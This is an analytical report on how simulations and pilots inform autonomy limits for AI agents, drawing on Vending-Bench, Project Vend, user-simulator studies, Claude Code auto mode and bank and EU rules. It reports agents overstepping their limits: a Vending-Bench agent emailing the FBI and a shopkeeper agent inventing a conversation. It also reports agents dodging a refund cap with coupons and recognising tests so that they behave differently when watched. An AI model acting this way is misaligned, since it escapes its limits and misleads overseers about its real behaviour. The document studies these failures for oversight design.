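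The simulator uses a formula to model customers' purchases. GPT-4o chooses each product's reference price, normal level of sales and sensitivity to price. If the sensitivity is 2, for example, charging 10% above the reference price cuts sales by about 20%. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. The simulated customers can buy less, but they can't ask for a discount, lie or joke.

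| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Each model ran five times. Most of the serious failures began with the same small mistake: the agent sent its helper to restock on the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. The goods came later that day, so waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent often started doing something irrelevant instead. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, discovered that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, putting its losses at 24 dollars. The score would include those fees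 but not the email, which a real company would probably mind much more.

The score also counts unsold goods at their purchase price, so over-ordering does not lower it. Only one of the ten runs by the two leading models finished with more cash than the original 500 dollars, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from storage.

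### The same business with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the real shop, a small fridge and some baskets that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions, some of which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and asked it not to order far more than the machine could hold. Part of this business was artificial too, because Andon Labs, which did the restocking, also played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The customers were real but unusual, since they worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to make the shop go wrong.

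The shop lost money. Customers persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and then to apply those discounts to other people's purchases. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for 15 dollars online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent agreed with the criticism and announced an end to discount codes, but began offering them again within days.

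Vending-Bench could not have produced most of these problems, because it used a formula to calculate demand and had no customers who could ask for lower prices. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree with people, which could do no damage in a simulation without people. The simulated market also had nothing like the staff fridge next to the shop, which held free cans of the Coke Zero that the agent was selling for $3.

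Other failures did have a precedent in the simulation, where GPT-4o mini had set its prices too low. The strangest episode in the office also resembled the simulated breakdowns. On 31 March 2025 the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and when staff questioned this it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. An agent in the simulation had likewise raised an alarm with the FBI because of a false belief about its own situation.

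The most common failure in simulation was misjudging whether an order had arrived. Anthropic does not list this among the deployed agent's faults, and reports that the agent monitored its stock and reordered successfully. This may be because the model was newer or because people did the restocking. A company that had read the benchmark and spent its time on delivery tracking would have been poorly prepared to deal with customers.

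### Tighter procedures and a manager with a veto

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the set-up, and Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers the results. The shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost and could collect money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

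According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a set procedure. Before quoting for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Quoted prices tended to rise and delivery times to lengthen, but both became more realistic. The agent still made all the decisions it had made before.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, did less well. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which give up an item's full price, while a discount gives up only part. Chen's simulated agent had similarly got around a cap on refunds by using coupons, which the budget didn't count. Anthropic thinks the business may have made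 money in spite of its chief executive. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots, so a simulation in which the approver judges independently would have made this arrangement look better than it was.

The remaining failures mostly involved people who said plausible things. An engineer proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and announced that a member of staff was now chief executive.

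It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new rules, because models, tools, instructions and customer behavior all changed during the same months. Anthropic says it helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. When the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom hosted a machine, new customers soon manipulated its agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). A company that measured the shop only in its last quiet months might have credited the procedures with an improvement that came partly from customers losing interest.

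### From a fridge to a staffed store

Andon Labs has since extended both the simulation and the real business. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and a version called Arena, in which several agents run competing machines. The real business became a shop with employees in April 2026, when the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease and told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space.

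Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI running the store, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. Only months earlier, a colleague had to tell the office agent that it had no authority to hire anyone. By June, Andon Labs also had AI-run cafés, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026).

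The reported results are anecdotes. The main finding in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) is that the agent overordered candles, which doesn't show whether the store makes money. Profit may also be the wrong test, since Backlund told ABC News that the aim was to learn how models behave in situations likely to become common (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*).

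The build-up of candles has a precedent in Vending-Bench, where the most successful run also piled up stock. The simulator recorded this behaviour, but the scoring rewarded it. Valuing old stock at its clearance price would have been enough to flag the behaviour as a problem. The original benchmark has no task like interviewing a job applicant, so its results can't show whether an agent should be allowed to do that alone.

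### Simulated customers against real ones

Two studies give a clearer comparison than the vending one because they change only the customer. Both use τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline or retail requests with software tools while a language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database matches the correct result.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Its success rates were below 63.6% with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble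 following the role, not to realism.

The simulated customers made the job easier than people did. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. It wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. In one task, a man returning an air purifier typed his name and postcode, gave other details only when asked, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three for the same task.

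A gap of this size could change an autonomy limit. A drop in success from 77.8% to 63.6% multiplies the failure rate by about 1.6. If the refund agent's simulated error rate of 4% were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be about 6.6%, and the best cap would fall from 200 euros to about 108. Keeping the 200-euro cap would then cost a shop nearly 1,200 euros a month compared with using the lower one.

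Simulations can underestimate an agent's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and people from four countries as customers. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With US participants the agent averaged 45.2%, close to the simulated figure because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. On the tasks it never completed for simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, while on those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

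Part of the result for the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty in five runs, and an agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. A task that failed all five runs by chance would look easier in any second test, whether the customers were real or simulated. Chance doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. GPT-4o completed about 68% of all retail tasks with simulated customers, so tasks that scored 60% by bad luck should have improved on a second try.

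Averages also hid differences between customers. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 people. A company that set one limit from simulated averages could give some customers much worse service without seeing it in the results.

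Neither study shows whether real customers would change the ranking of agents, because each tested only one agent with people. If two agents face the same simulated customer, much of the simulation's error may cancel in the comparison, but not when the agents differ in something the simulation makes easy. For example, a policy of asking a clarifying question before acting looks like a waste of time if every simulated customer gives all the details at the start. Comparing results across simulators is riskier. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%.

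A simulated customer can also fail to notice a real difference between two agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request for a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. One agent delivers image files and the other delivers only the prompts for making them, but the simulated user responds about equally warmly to both, so ranking the agents by its feedback would produce a tie.

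People's judgments also differ from the automatic check's results. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and thought that 33% of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. They take this as a sign that the check misses what customers care about. It does, but a refund desk needs both measures, because customers can't easily tell whether the agent changed the right record and will be happy to get a refund they weren't owed.

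More realistic instructions may not make simulated customers more like real ones. Zhou and colleagues told one model to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and less forthcoming at the start, as intended, but also twice as hesitant as people. Its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similarly limited use of simulation at the Brazilian bank Nubank, which screens versions of a customer-service agent this way before measuring business results with live customers.

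### The limit on paper and the limit in use

People who run a simulation have to assume that users will keep to the limit they are given. Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how far users can depart from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could permanently approve a type of command or switch the prompts off.

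New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, or may give the agent harder work.

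Anthropic's study of these records, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, concludes that users give the agent less freedom than it could handle. Among the longest stretches of work, the time before the agent stopped grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The study contrasts these times with an estimate by METR, a research organisation, that a Claude model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The gap between 45 minutes and five hours doesn't measure unused autonomy, however. According to the passage quoted by Ftrain, METR's figure describes how long a human would need, not how long the agent runs, and METR's tests involve no interruptions or real consequences.

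Later figures suggest that many users were giving the agent more freedom than the approval prompts implied. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual prompts. They rejected it 13.6% of the time.

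The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is close to the measurement Turan wanted. Even at the start of a session, the testers did worse than his most tired reviewer. They had little to lose because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. Engineers protecting their own systems would probably do better.

If the rate did apply, and dangerous commands were equally common in every session, human approval would stop about 10% of dangerous commands, given that a quarter of sessions are unchecked. A simulation that assumed the default setting was always in use and the user was attentive would put the figure near 100%.

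In August 2026, Anthropic responded by making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval if it can't make progress. In the same test, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything as well would have added very little.

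Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic also sells the product, and it says auto mode users complete more work. Still, a limit that annoys people so much that they switch it off may protect them less than a looser one they leave on, and a simulation of the agent alone wouldn't show this.

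### Agents that recognise a test

Even a fully accurate simulation can mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result. Tian describes an incentive for this, but training could also make it a habit if the model was often scored in settings that look like tests.

Some simulations are easy for models to recognise. In the worst o3-mini run on Vending-Bench in 2025, the agent repeatedly said it was "advancing the simulation to the next day". In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the conventional tests and mistook only about one in twenty real conversations for a test.

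Suppose a refund agent wrongly pays 10% of claims when it takes the customer to be real and 1% when it takes the case to be a test. At those recognition rates, its measured error rate would be 1.1% in a conventional test and about 9.5% in use. In the earlier refund example, an agent needs no cap at 1.1%, but at 9.5% it should decide only claims below about 70 euros.

The recognition rates alone don't show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI asked the model to classify conversations, and a model that can identify a test when asked may never do so while working. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so searching its output for phrases like o3-mini's would miss some cases. o3-mini had stopped using its tools altogether, so its wording is weak evidence of how it would run a real machine. To measure the effect on behaviour, an evaluator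 has to keep the task the same, vary only the signs that it is a test, and compare what the agent does.

The bias could also make an agent look worse, if it takes risks in a simulation that it would avoid in the real world. Such risk-taking would be harmless only while the simulation stays cut off from real systems, and in 2026 agents in several evaluations that were meant to be cut off reached the systems of real organisations.

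### Finding the cause of a gap

Results in use can differ from the forecast because the simulator was wrong from the start or because the situation has changed since the test. Both happened with the office shop. Vending-Bench did not include customers who bargain, which made it a flawed guide to that shop. The shop also ran on a different model from any in the original benchmark, its customers lost interest in tricking it, and its work grew to include custom clothing and branches in other cities.

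An organisation can separate these causes by rerunning the simulation and replacing one assumption at a time with what actually happened. In this invented example, the refund shop forecast that its agent would wrongly pay 4% of claims, but six months later the actual rate was 9%.

| Run | Error rate | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | 4.0% | – |
| With real customers' messages from the first week | 6.0% | Simulated customers were unrealistic |
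| With customers' messages from the sixth month | 7.5% | Customers changed |
| With the current mix of claims | 8.0% | The task changed |
| With the supplier's current model | 8.5% | The model changed |
| Live result | 9.0% | Other faults in the simulator |

In this case the simulator accounts for 2.5 of the 5 points. Better simulated customers would prevent only part of the error next time, because another 1.5 points came from customers learning after the launch what the agent would accept. The first week's messages are the best available record of how people behaved before they learned this. The shop would have to replay the messages one reply at a time, as OpenAI did. The shares can also depend on the order of the replacements. For example, if the new model is especially weak against practised bargainers, putting it in before the later messages would assign less of the increase to the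 model and more to the customers.

The method also requires the old model, which the supplier may withdraw. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it had been retired in October 2025. A shop that expects an upgrade should run the current model on recent cases while that model is still available.

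## From simulated results to an authorised limit

When a shop sets its first limit, it has only simulated results, and these can mislead it even if the simulator is sound. Once it has six months of live results, it can trace where its forecast went wrong.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an organisation simulates five equally good delegation policies and picks the one with the highest estimated score. The scores differ only by chance, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 2 percentage points each. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen policy's score is about 2.3 points too high on average. With 20 equally good policies, it is about 3.7 points too high.

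The problem is smaller when the policies really differ. If one of the five were 5 points better than the rest, the winner's score would be only about 0.7 points too high on average. Shared random draws help too, because they move all the scores up or down together, which doesn't affect which one wins. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected overstatement for five equal policies is

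$$1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where σ is the standard error. A correlation of 0.75 cuts the overstatement from 2.3 points to 1.2, as would running four times as many cases.

Scoring the winner again on fresh cases gives an estimate without this bias, but the organisation then has to accept that estimate. If it rejects the winner because its new score is disappointing, and adopts the runner-up based on its original score, the bias returns.

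Real comparisons are often noisier than this example. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, added a written operating procedure to agents' instructions on a simulated healthcare benchmark. On 25 tasks that involved asking an insurer to approve treatment, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 24% to 40%, with a 95% interval for the second figure of 23% to 59%. That is a gain of four tasks, and even if the procedure caused no new failures, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. Two other models each gained 20 percentage points on these tasks, which makes a real effect more likely.

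Johnson and Naimi then replaced the general procedure with a checklist for each task and reported 84% success. They got that figure by making five attempts at each task and selecting one based on how well the attempts agreed. With a single attempt, the rate was 68%, so a company that plans to pay for only one attempt should use that figure.

### What a clean record can hide

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent simulated runs without a breach, such as a refund outside its limit. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the runs rule out only rates above about 1%, or 100 breaches in 10,000 cases. More generally, n clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence, so ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

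Whether a 1% breach rate is acceptable depends on what each breach costs. In the refund example, a 200-euro cap is expected to save 3,000 euros a month compared with having no agent. With 1,000 claims a month, that rate means ten breaches, which would cancel the saving if each cost 300 euros.

Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent. If an organisation runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the scenario alone determines whether a breach occurs, the repeats add no information. Thirty scenarios without a breach rule out only breach rates above about 10%.

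Testing the dangerous cases directly is more efficient. Suppose breaches can happen only when a customer's message contains planted instructions, and 2% of messages do. Then 300 runs on such messages without a breach put the breach rate at no more than 1% for those messages and 0.02% overall. This calculation fails if other messages can also cause breaches or if attacks become more common. Where software can block the harmful action outright, testing the block is usually better than estimating how often the agent would attempt it.

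### How wrong the forecast can be

The refund shop chose a 200-euro cap based on a forecast error rate of 4%. The table shows the monthly cost in euros at other error rates.

| True error rate | No agent | Cap of 120 | Cap of 200 | Best cap and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7,000 | 4,480 | 4,000 | 200 (4,000) |
| 6% | 7,000 | 5,200 | 6,000 | 120 (5,200) |
| 8% | 7,000 | 5,920 | 8,000 | 86 (5,714) |
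| 10% | 7,000 | 6,640 | 10,000 | 67 (6,000) |

If the real error rate is 6%, the 200-euro cap costs 6,000 euros a month instead of the expected 4,000, and the best cap falls to 120 euros, which costs 5,200. The 200-euro cap is better than using no agent only if the error rate is below 7%, while the 120-euro cap is better up to 11%. A manager who doubts the 4% estimate might reasonably choose the 120-euro cap, even though it costs 480 euros a month more if the estimate is right.

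For any fixed cap, the cost rises linearly with the error rate, so the cap with the lowest expected cost depends only on the average of the rates the shop considers possible. If it considers 4%, 6% and 8% equally likely, it should choose 120 euros, the best cap for the average rate of 6%. Using the average doesn't work if large losses do disproportionate harm, for example by bankrupting the shop.

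More runs reduce some of this uncertainty. If the agent wrongly pays 16 of 400 simulated claims, the 95% interval for its simulated error rate is 2.5% to 6.4%. With 64 errors in 1,600 claims, the interval is 3.1% to 5.1%. Extra runs average out random variation in the cases and in the language model's wording. They also reduce how much the winning policy's performance is overestimated and tighten the upper bound on the rate of rare harm.

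But they don't correct a bias in the simulator. If simulated customers are so easy to deal with that the error rate comes out too low by an amount B, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + B^2,$$

where p is the simulated rate and n the number of claims. With p at 4% and B at 2 points, the typical error is 2.2 points after 400 claims and still 2.0 after 10,000. Extra runs also can't reveal a kind of claim that the simulator never generates, correct a faulty answer key or stop an agent from behaving better when it recognises a test. After a few hundred runs, the shop would often learn more from a small set of real customer messages, or from planting known errors to see how many its staff catch.

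### When a pilot is worth its cost

A pilot is worth paying for if its plausible results would change the decision. For example, the shop that considers error rates of 4%, 6% and 8% equally likely sets a 120-euro cap without more information, and expects to pay 5,200 euros a month. If it knew the rate, it would choose the best cap for that rate, and its average cost would be about 4,970 euros. Knowing the rate exactly is therefore worth about 230 euros a month, or 2,700 euros a year.

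A pilot provides only an estimate. If staff recheck 200 of the agent's live claim decisions and the shop adjusts the cap accordingly, it can expect to save about 110 euros a month, or 1,300 a year. Rechecking costs 6 euros a claim, or 1,200 euros in total, so one shop would barely break even over a year. A chain of 20 such shops with the same agent and similar customers would save about 26,000 euros a year from the same check.

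This calculation includes only the uncertainty that the shop has thought of. A pilot can also reveal a failure that nobody put in the simulator, as when real customers talked Anthropic's office agent into discounts. This possibility is a good reason to run a pilot in an unfamiliar setting even when the calculation is close. It is a weaker reason when the harm is rare and severe, because 200 cases without harm rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

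### Scope, stopping rules and rollback

The pilot's scope limits how much the shop can lose. Suppose the pilot covers 200 claims, capped at 120 euros each and averaging 60 euros. If the agent wrongly paid all of them, the shop would lose 12,000 euros, as long as software enforces the cap. The agent would decide 600 claims a month at this cap, so the pilot would take ten days.

Random assignment makes the result easier to interpret. If the Commonwealth Bank had first sent a random half of its callers to the voice bot, it could have compared the staff minutes each group needed, including repeat calls. Waiting times would have been harder to compare, because both groups would have joined the same queue for staff.

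The organisation should write its stopping rules before the pilot starts, since a manager who wants the agent to succeed can always find a reason to wait another week. Testing the results every week for statistical significance raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 19% after ten tests at the usual 5% level.

A running count of errors avoids this. For example, the shop could lower the cap to 60 euros if the agent makes its fifteenth wrong payment within the first 200 claims.

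| True error rate | Chance that the rule lowers the cap |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5% |
| 6% | 22% |
| 10% | 91% |

The rule rarely interrupts an agent that performs as forecast. At a 10% error rate it usually acts, and the lower cap is close to the best one for that rate. At 6% it sometimes lowers the cap unnecessarily. The rule works only if staff find the errors, so they have to check all 200 claims. Any errors they miss will delay the stop. More serious events need a separate rule. For example, a single payment above the cap should return all claims to staff at once, because it means the software limit has failed.

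Ten days won't show whether customers learn to exploit the agent. The shop could check another 200 claims each month for six months under the same rule. If the error rate stayed at 4%, the chance of a false alarm in that time would be about 9%.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier policy, requires people who can still do the work. The Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within weeks. If it had waited six months, it would probably have had to recruit and train replacements. The shop should keep enough clerks to handle the 600 claims that could return to them, and test the rollback once before it is needed.

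Rolling back the policy doesn't undo the agent's mistakes. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency suggests in guidance for its bank examiners that after a failure a bank may identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify the remedy. The shop can do this only if the agent's log links each decision to a customer. It can't rely on complaints to find every affected customer, because someone wrongly refused may never complain.

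### Recording who authorised what

A simulated result doesn't authorise anything until someone with that authority accepts it. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Jonny Holmström (2026) proposes recording that decision in a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in one workflow. Unlike a reward contract, it doesn't score or pay anyone. (This Holmström is an information-systems researcher, not the economist behind the theory of delegation.)

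The contract assigns the agent to one of three autonomy tiers. Under Advisory, the agent drafts or recommends and a person acts. Under Conditional Automation, it acts alone when specified checks pass. For example, a billing agent might send a standard reply about an invoice only if the ledger matches and the customer hasn't mentioned hardship or fraud. Under Delegated Execution, it completes a class of routine cases without prior approval, subject to logging and monitoring. Moving to a higher tier requires a new decision based on evidence from that workflow.

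The template also records prohibited actions, the evidence needed before acting, conditions for escalation, the largest permissible loss, and who can suspend the agent. An accountable manager and a business owner sign at every tier. If the agent can act alone, a technical reviewer and a risk, legal or security reviewer must sign too. Jonny Holmström recommends a governed pilot when the terms are clear but the agent's performance is unproven. He considers a capable agent with unclear terms the most hazardous case, because its success encourages people to give it more work before anyone has set limits. He works through the billing example but reports no trial in an organisation.

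In *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, Buiting (2026) developed a more elaborate scheme with the Dutch business of CGI, an IT consultancy. Her Delegation Governance Architecture first sets the outer boundary of what an organisation could delegate. Within that boundary, someone classifies each action as permitted, requiring escalation or prohibited, and then specifies how to monitor the agent. If the organisation can't observe an action well enough to govern it, it has to narrow the delegation. A versioned record, the Delegation Decision Artefact, keeps each decision with its evidence and conditions, so reviewers can later see what changed and why.

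Buiting evaluated the scheme before any live use. She applied its central idea, though not the full architecture, to a proposed documentation system with four agents. After seeing an early outline, the designer of that system added controls for review and rollback. Six consultants at CGI answered a questionnaire, rating the expected relevance of agentic AI within two years at 3.8 out of 5 and the readiness of current processes to govern it at 2.7. Three of them joined a discussion and agreed that the problem was real.

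She then looked for the nine functions the architecture needs around it and found that six existed in part at CGI. The three missing functions, which were closest to the decision, were specifying the delegation, monitoring whether the agent stays within it, and authorising it. People at CGI already did related work, but nobody was accountable for these tasks. The evaluation suggests the scheme helps people notice unanswered questions. Neither Buiting nor Jonny Holmström has tested whether written records lead to better limits or fewer failures.

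A record for a simulated comparison should also include the forecast and the assumptions that would overturn it if they were wrong. The refund shop could record the following entries, which are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy limit | Decides claims up to 120 euros; software blocks anything higher |
| Reward contract | Stated target: keep net cost low. Supplier receives a fixed monthly fee |
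| Simulated evidence | 16 wrong payments in 400 fresh claims |
| Forecast | Monthly cost of 4,480 to 5,920 euros if the error rate is 4% to 8% |
| What would reverse the decision | An error rate above 11% |
| Untested assumption | Customers won't submit more false claims |
| Stopping rule | Cap falls to 60 euros at the fifteenth wrong payment in 200 claims |
| Rollback | Refunds manager can return all claims to staff |
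| Expiry | After six months, or when the model, tools, target or supplier's fee changes |

### What US bank guidance covers

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that one of Dixon's six delegation rules imitated. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance doesn't cover how a bank should set a limit for a language-model agent.

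It might still apply to the simulator. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A queue simulator calibrated on call records would probably qualify, but the refund shop's simple formula would not. For models in scope, the Federal Reserve describes the general practice as validating a model before first use, then comparing its results with real outcomes. It also recommends considering additional analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose. That recommendation would apply to a bank that built its simulator to plan rosters and now wants to use it to evaluate a voice agent.

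The OCC addressed agents separately in November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the term that US federal agencies now use for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks needn't assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that the OCC calls the framework a "living document", so the OCC can change it easily.

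Under the framework, examiners may consider how much harm a failure would do, whether the bank could reverse the action and how much the agent may do alone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Higher-risk uses may warrant tighter autonomy limits and more rigorous testing. Legal 500 reports that the OCC places real-time credit decisions in the highest of four illustrative risk tiers, and messages that an agent sends to customers on its own initiative in the second. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that banks should consider keeping records that let them reconstruct an agent's significant actions.

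Banks may have to answer such questions even without a binding rule. In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks what limits their agents had, who approved the agents' actions and how the bank could shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The article cites unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters.

### Where EU law separates simulation from a pilot

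Article 2 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test an agent on simulated job applicants without meeting the Act's requirements, though data-protection law still applies if the test uses real people's records.

Article 57 requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. Joining one is voluntary. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage.

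Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, it applies to providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include tools for selecting job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness. The provider must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last six months and may be extended once, by up to another six. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

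An ordinary refund agent isn't on the list, so the shop's pilot would not need this approval. An agent that interviewed and selected shop staff in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, probably would need it. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the supplier, but a company that develops its own hiring agent and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

### What should trigger a new simulation

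An authorisation becomes outdated when the evidence behind it does. Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises a single validation may be insufficient when a model update, a new prompt or a supplier's modification can change a system's behaviour. Buiting proposes that the organisation decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a review. How much work to repeat depends on what has changed.

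| Change | What may no longer hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The agent's error and escalation rates | Every candidate policy, on the same cases |
| New tool | The list of harmful actions open to the agent | Cases that use the new tool alone and with existing ones |
| New stated target | The direction and frequency of errors | Every cap under the new target |
| New payment rule | The supplier's choice of model and settings | The supplier's revised product, once available |
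| New kinds of customer or claim | The mix of cases | New cases; existing results with new weights |
| Fewer or busier reviewers | The share of errors that people catch | The same agent decisions with new catch rates |

Changes to the target are easy to overlook because they don't look technical. Jonny Holmström warns that a new operating target can make a safe arrangement unsafe, but his template's list of changes that call for reapproval omits targets. The list includes prompt changes, so it would cover a target written into the agent's prompt, but it could miss a new fee that the supplier earns for each closed ticket, because the agent's instructions would stay the same.

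Results from one model may not hold for another. Johnson and Naimi's general procedure raised Opus 4.8's success on insurance approvals by 16 points but had almost no effect on some other frontier models. With the task checklists, however, the newer Opus 5 succeeded on 72% of those tasks in a single attempt, close to Opus 4.8's 68%. An update may therefore change little, but the organisation has to run the cases to find out.

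The supplier may also change the model without announcing it. The shop can check for this by running a fixed set of old claims through the agent every week. It should not use those claims when writing or revising the agent's instructions, because an agent tuned to pass the weekly check could still pass it after getting worse at handling other claims.
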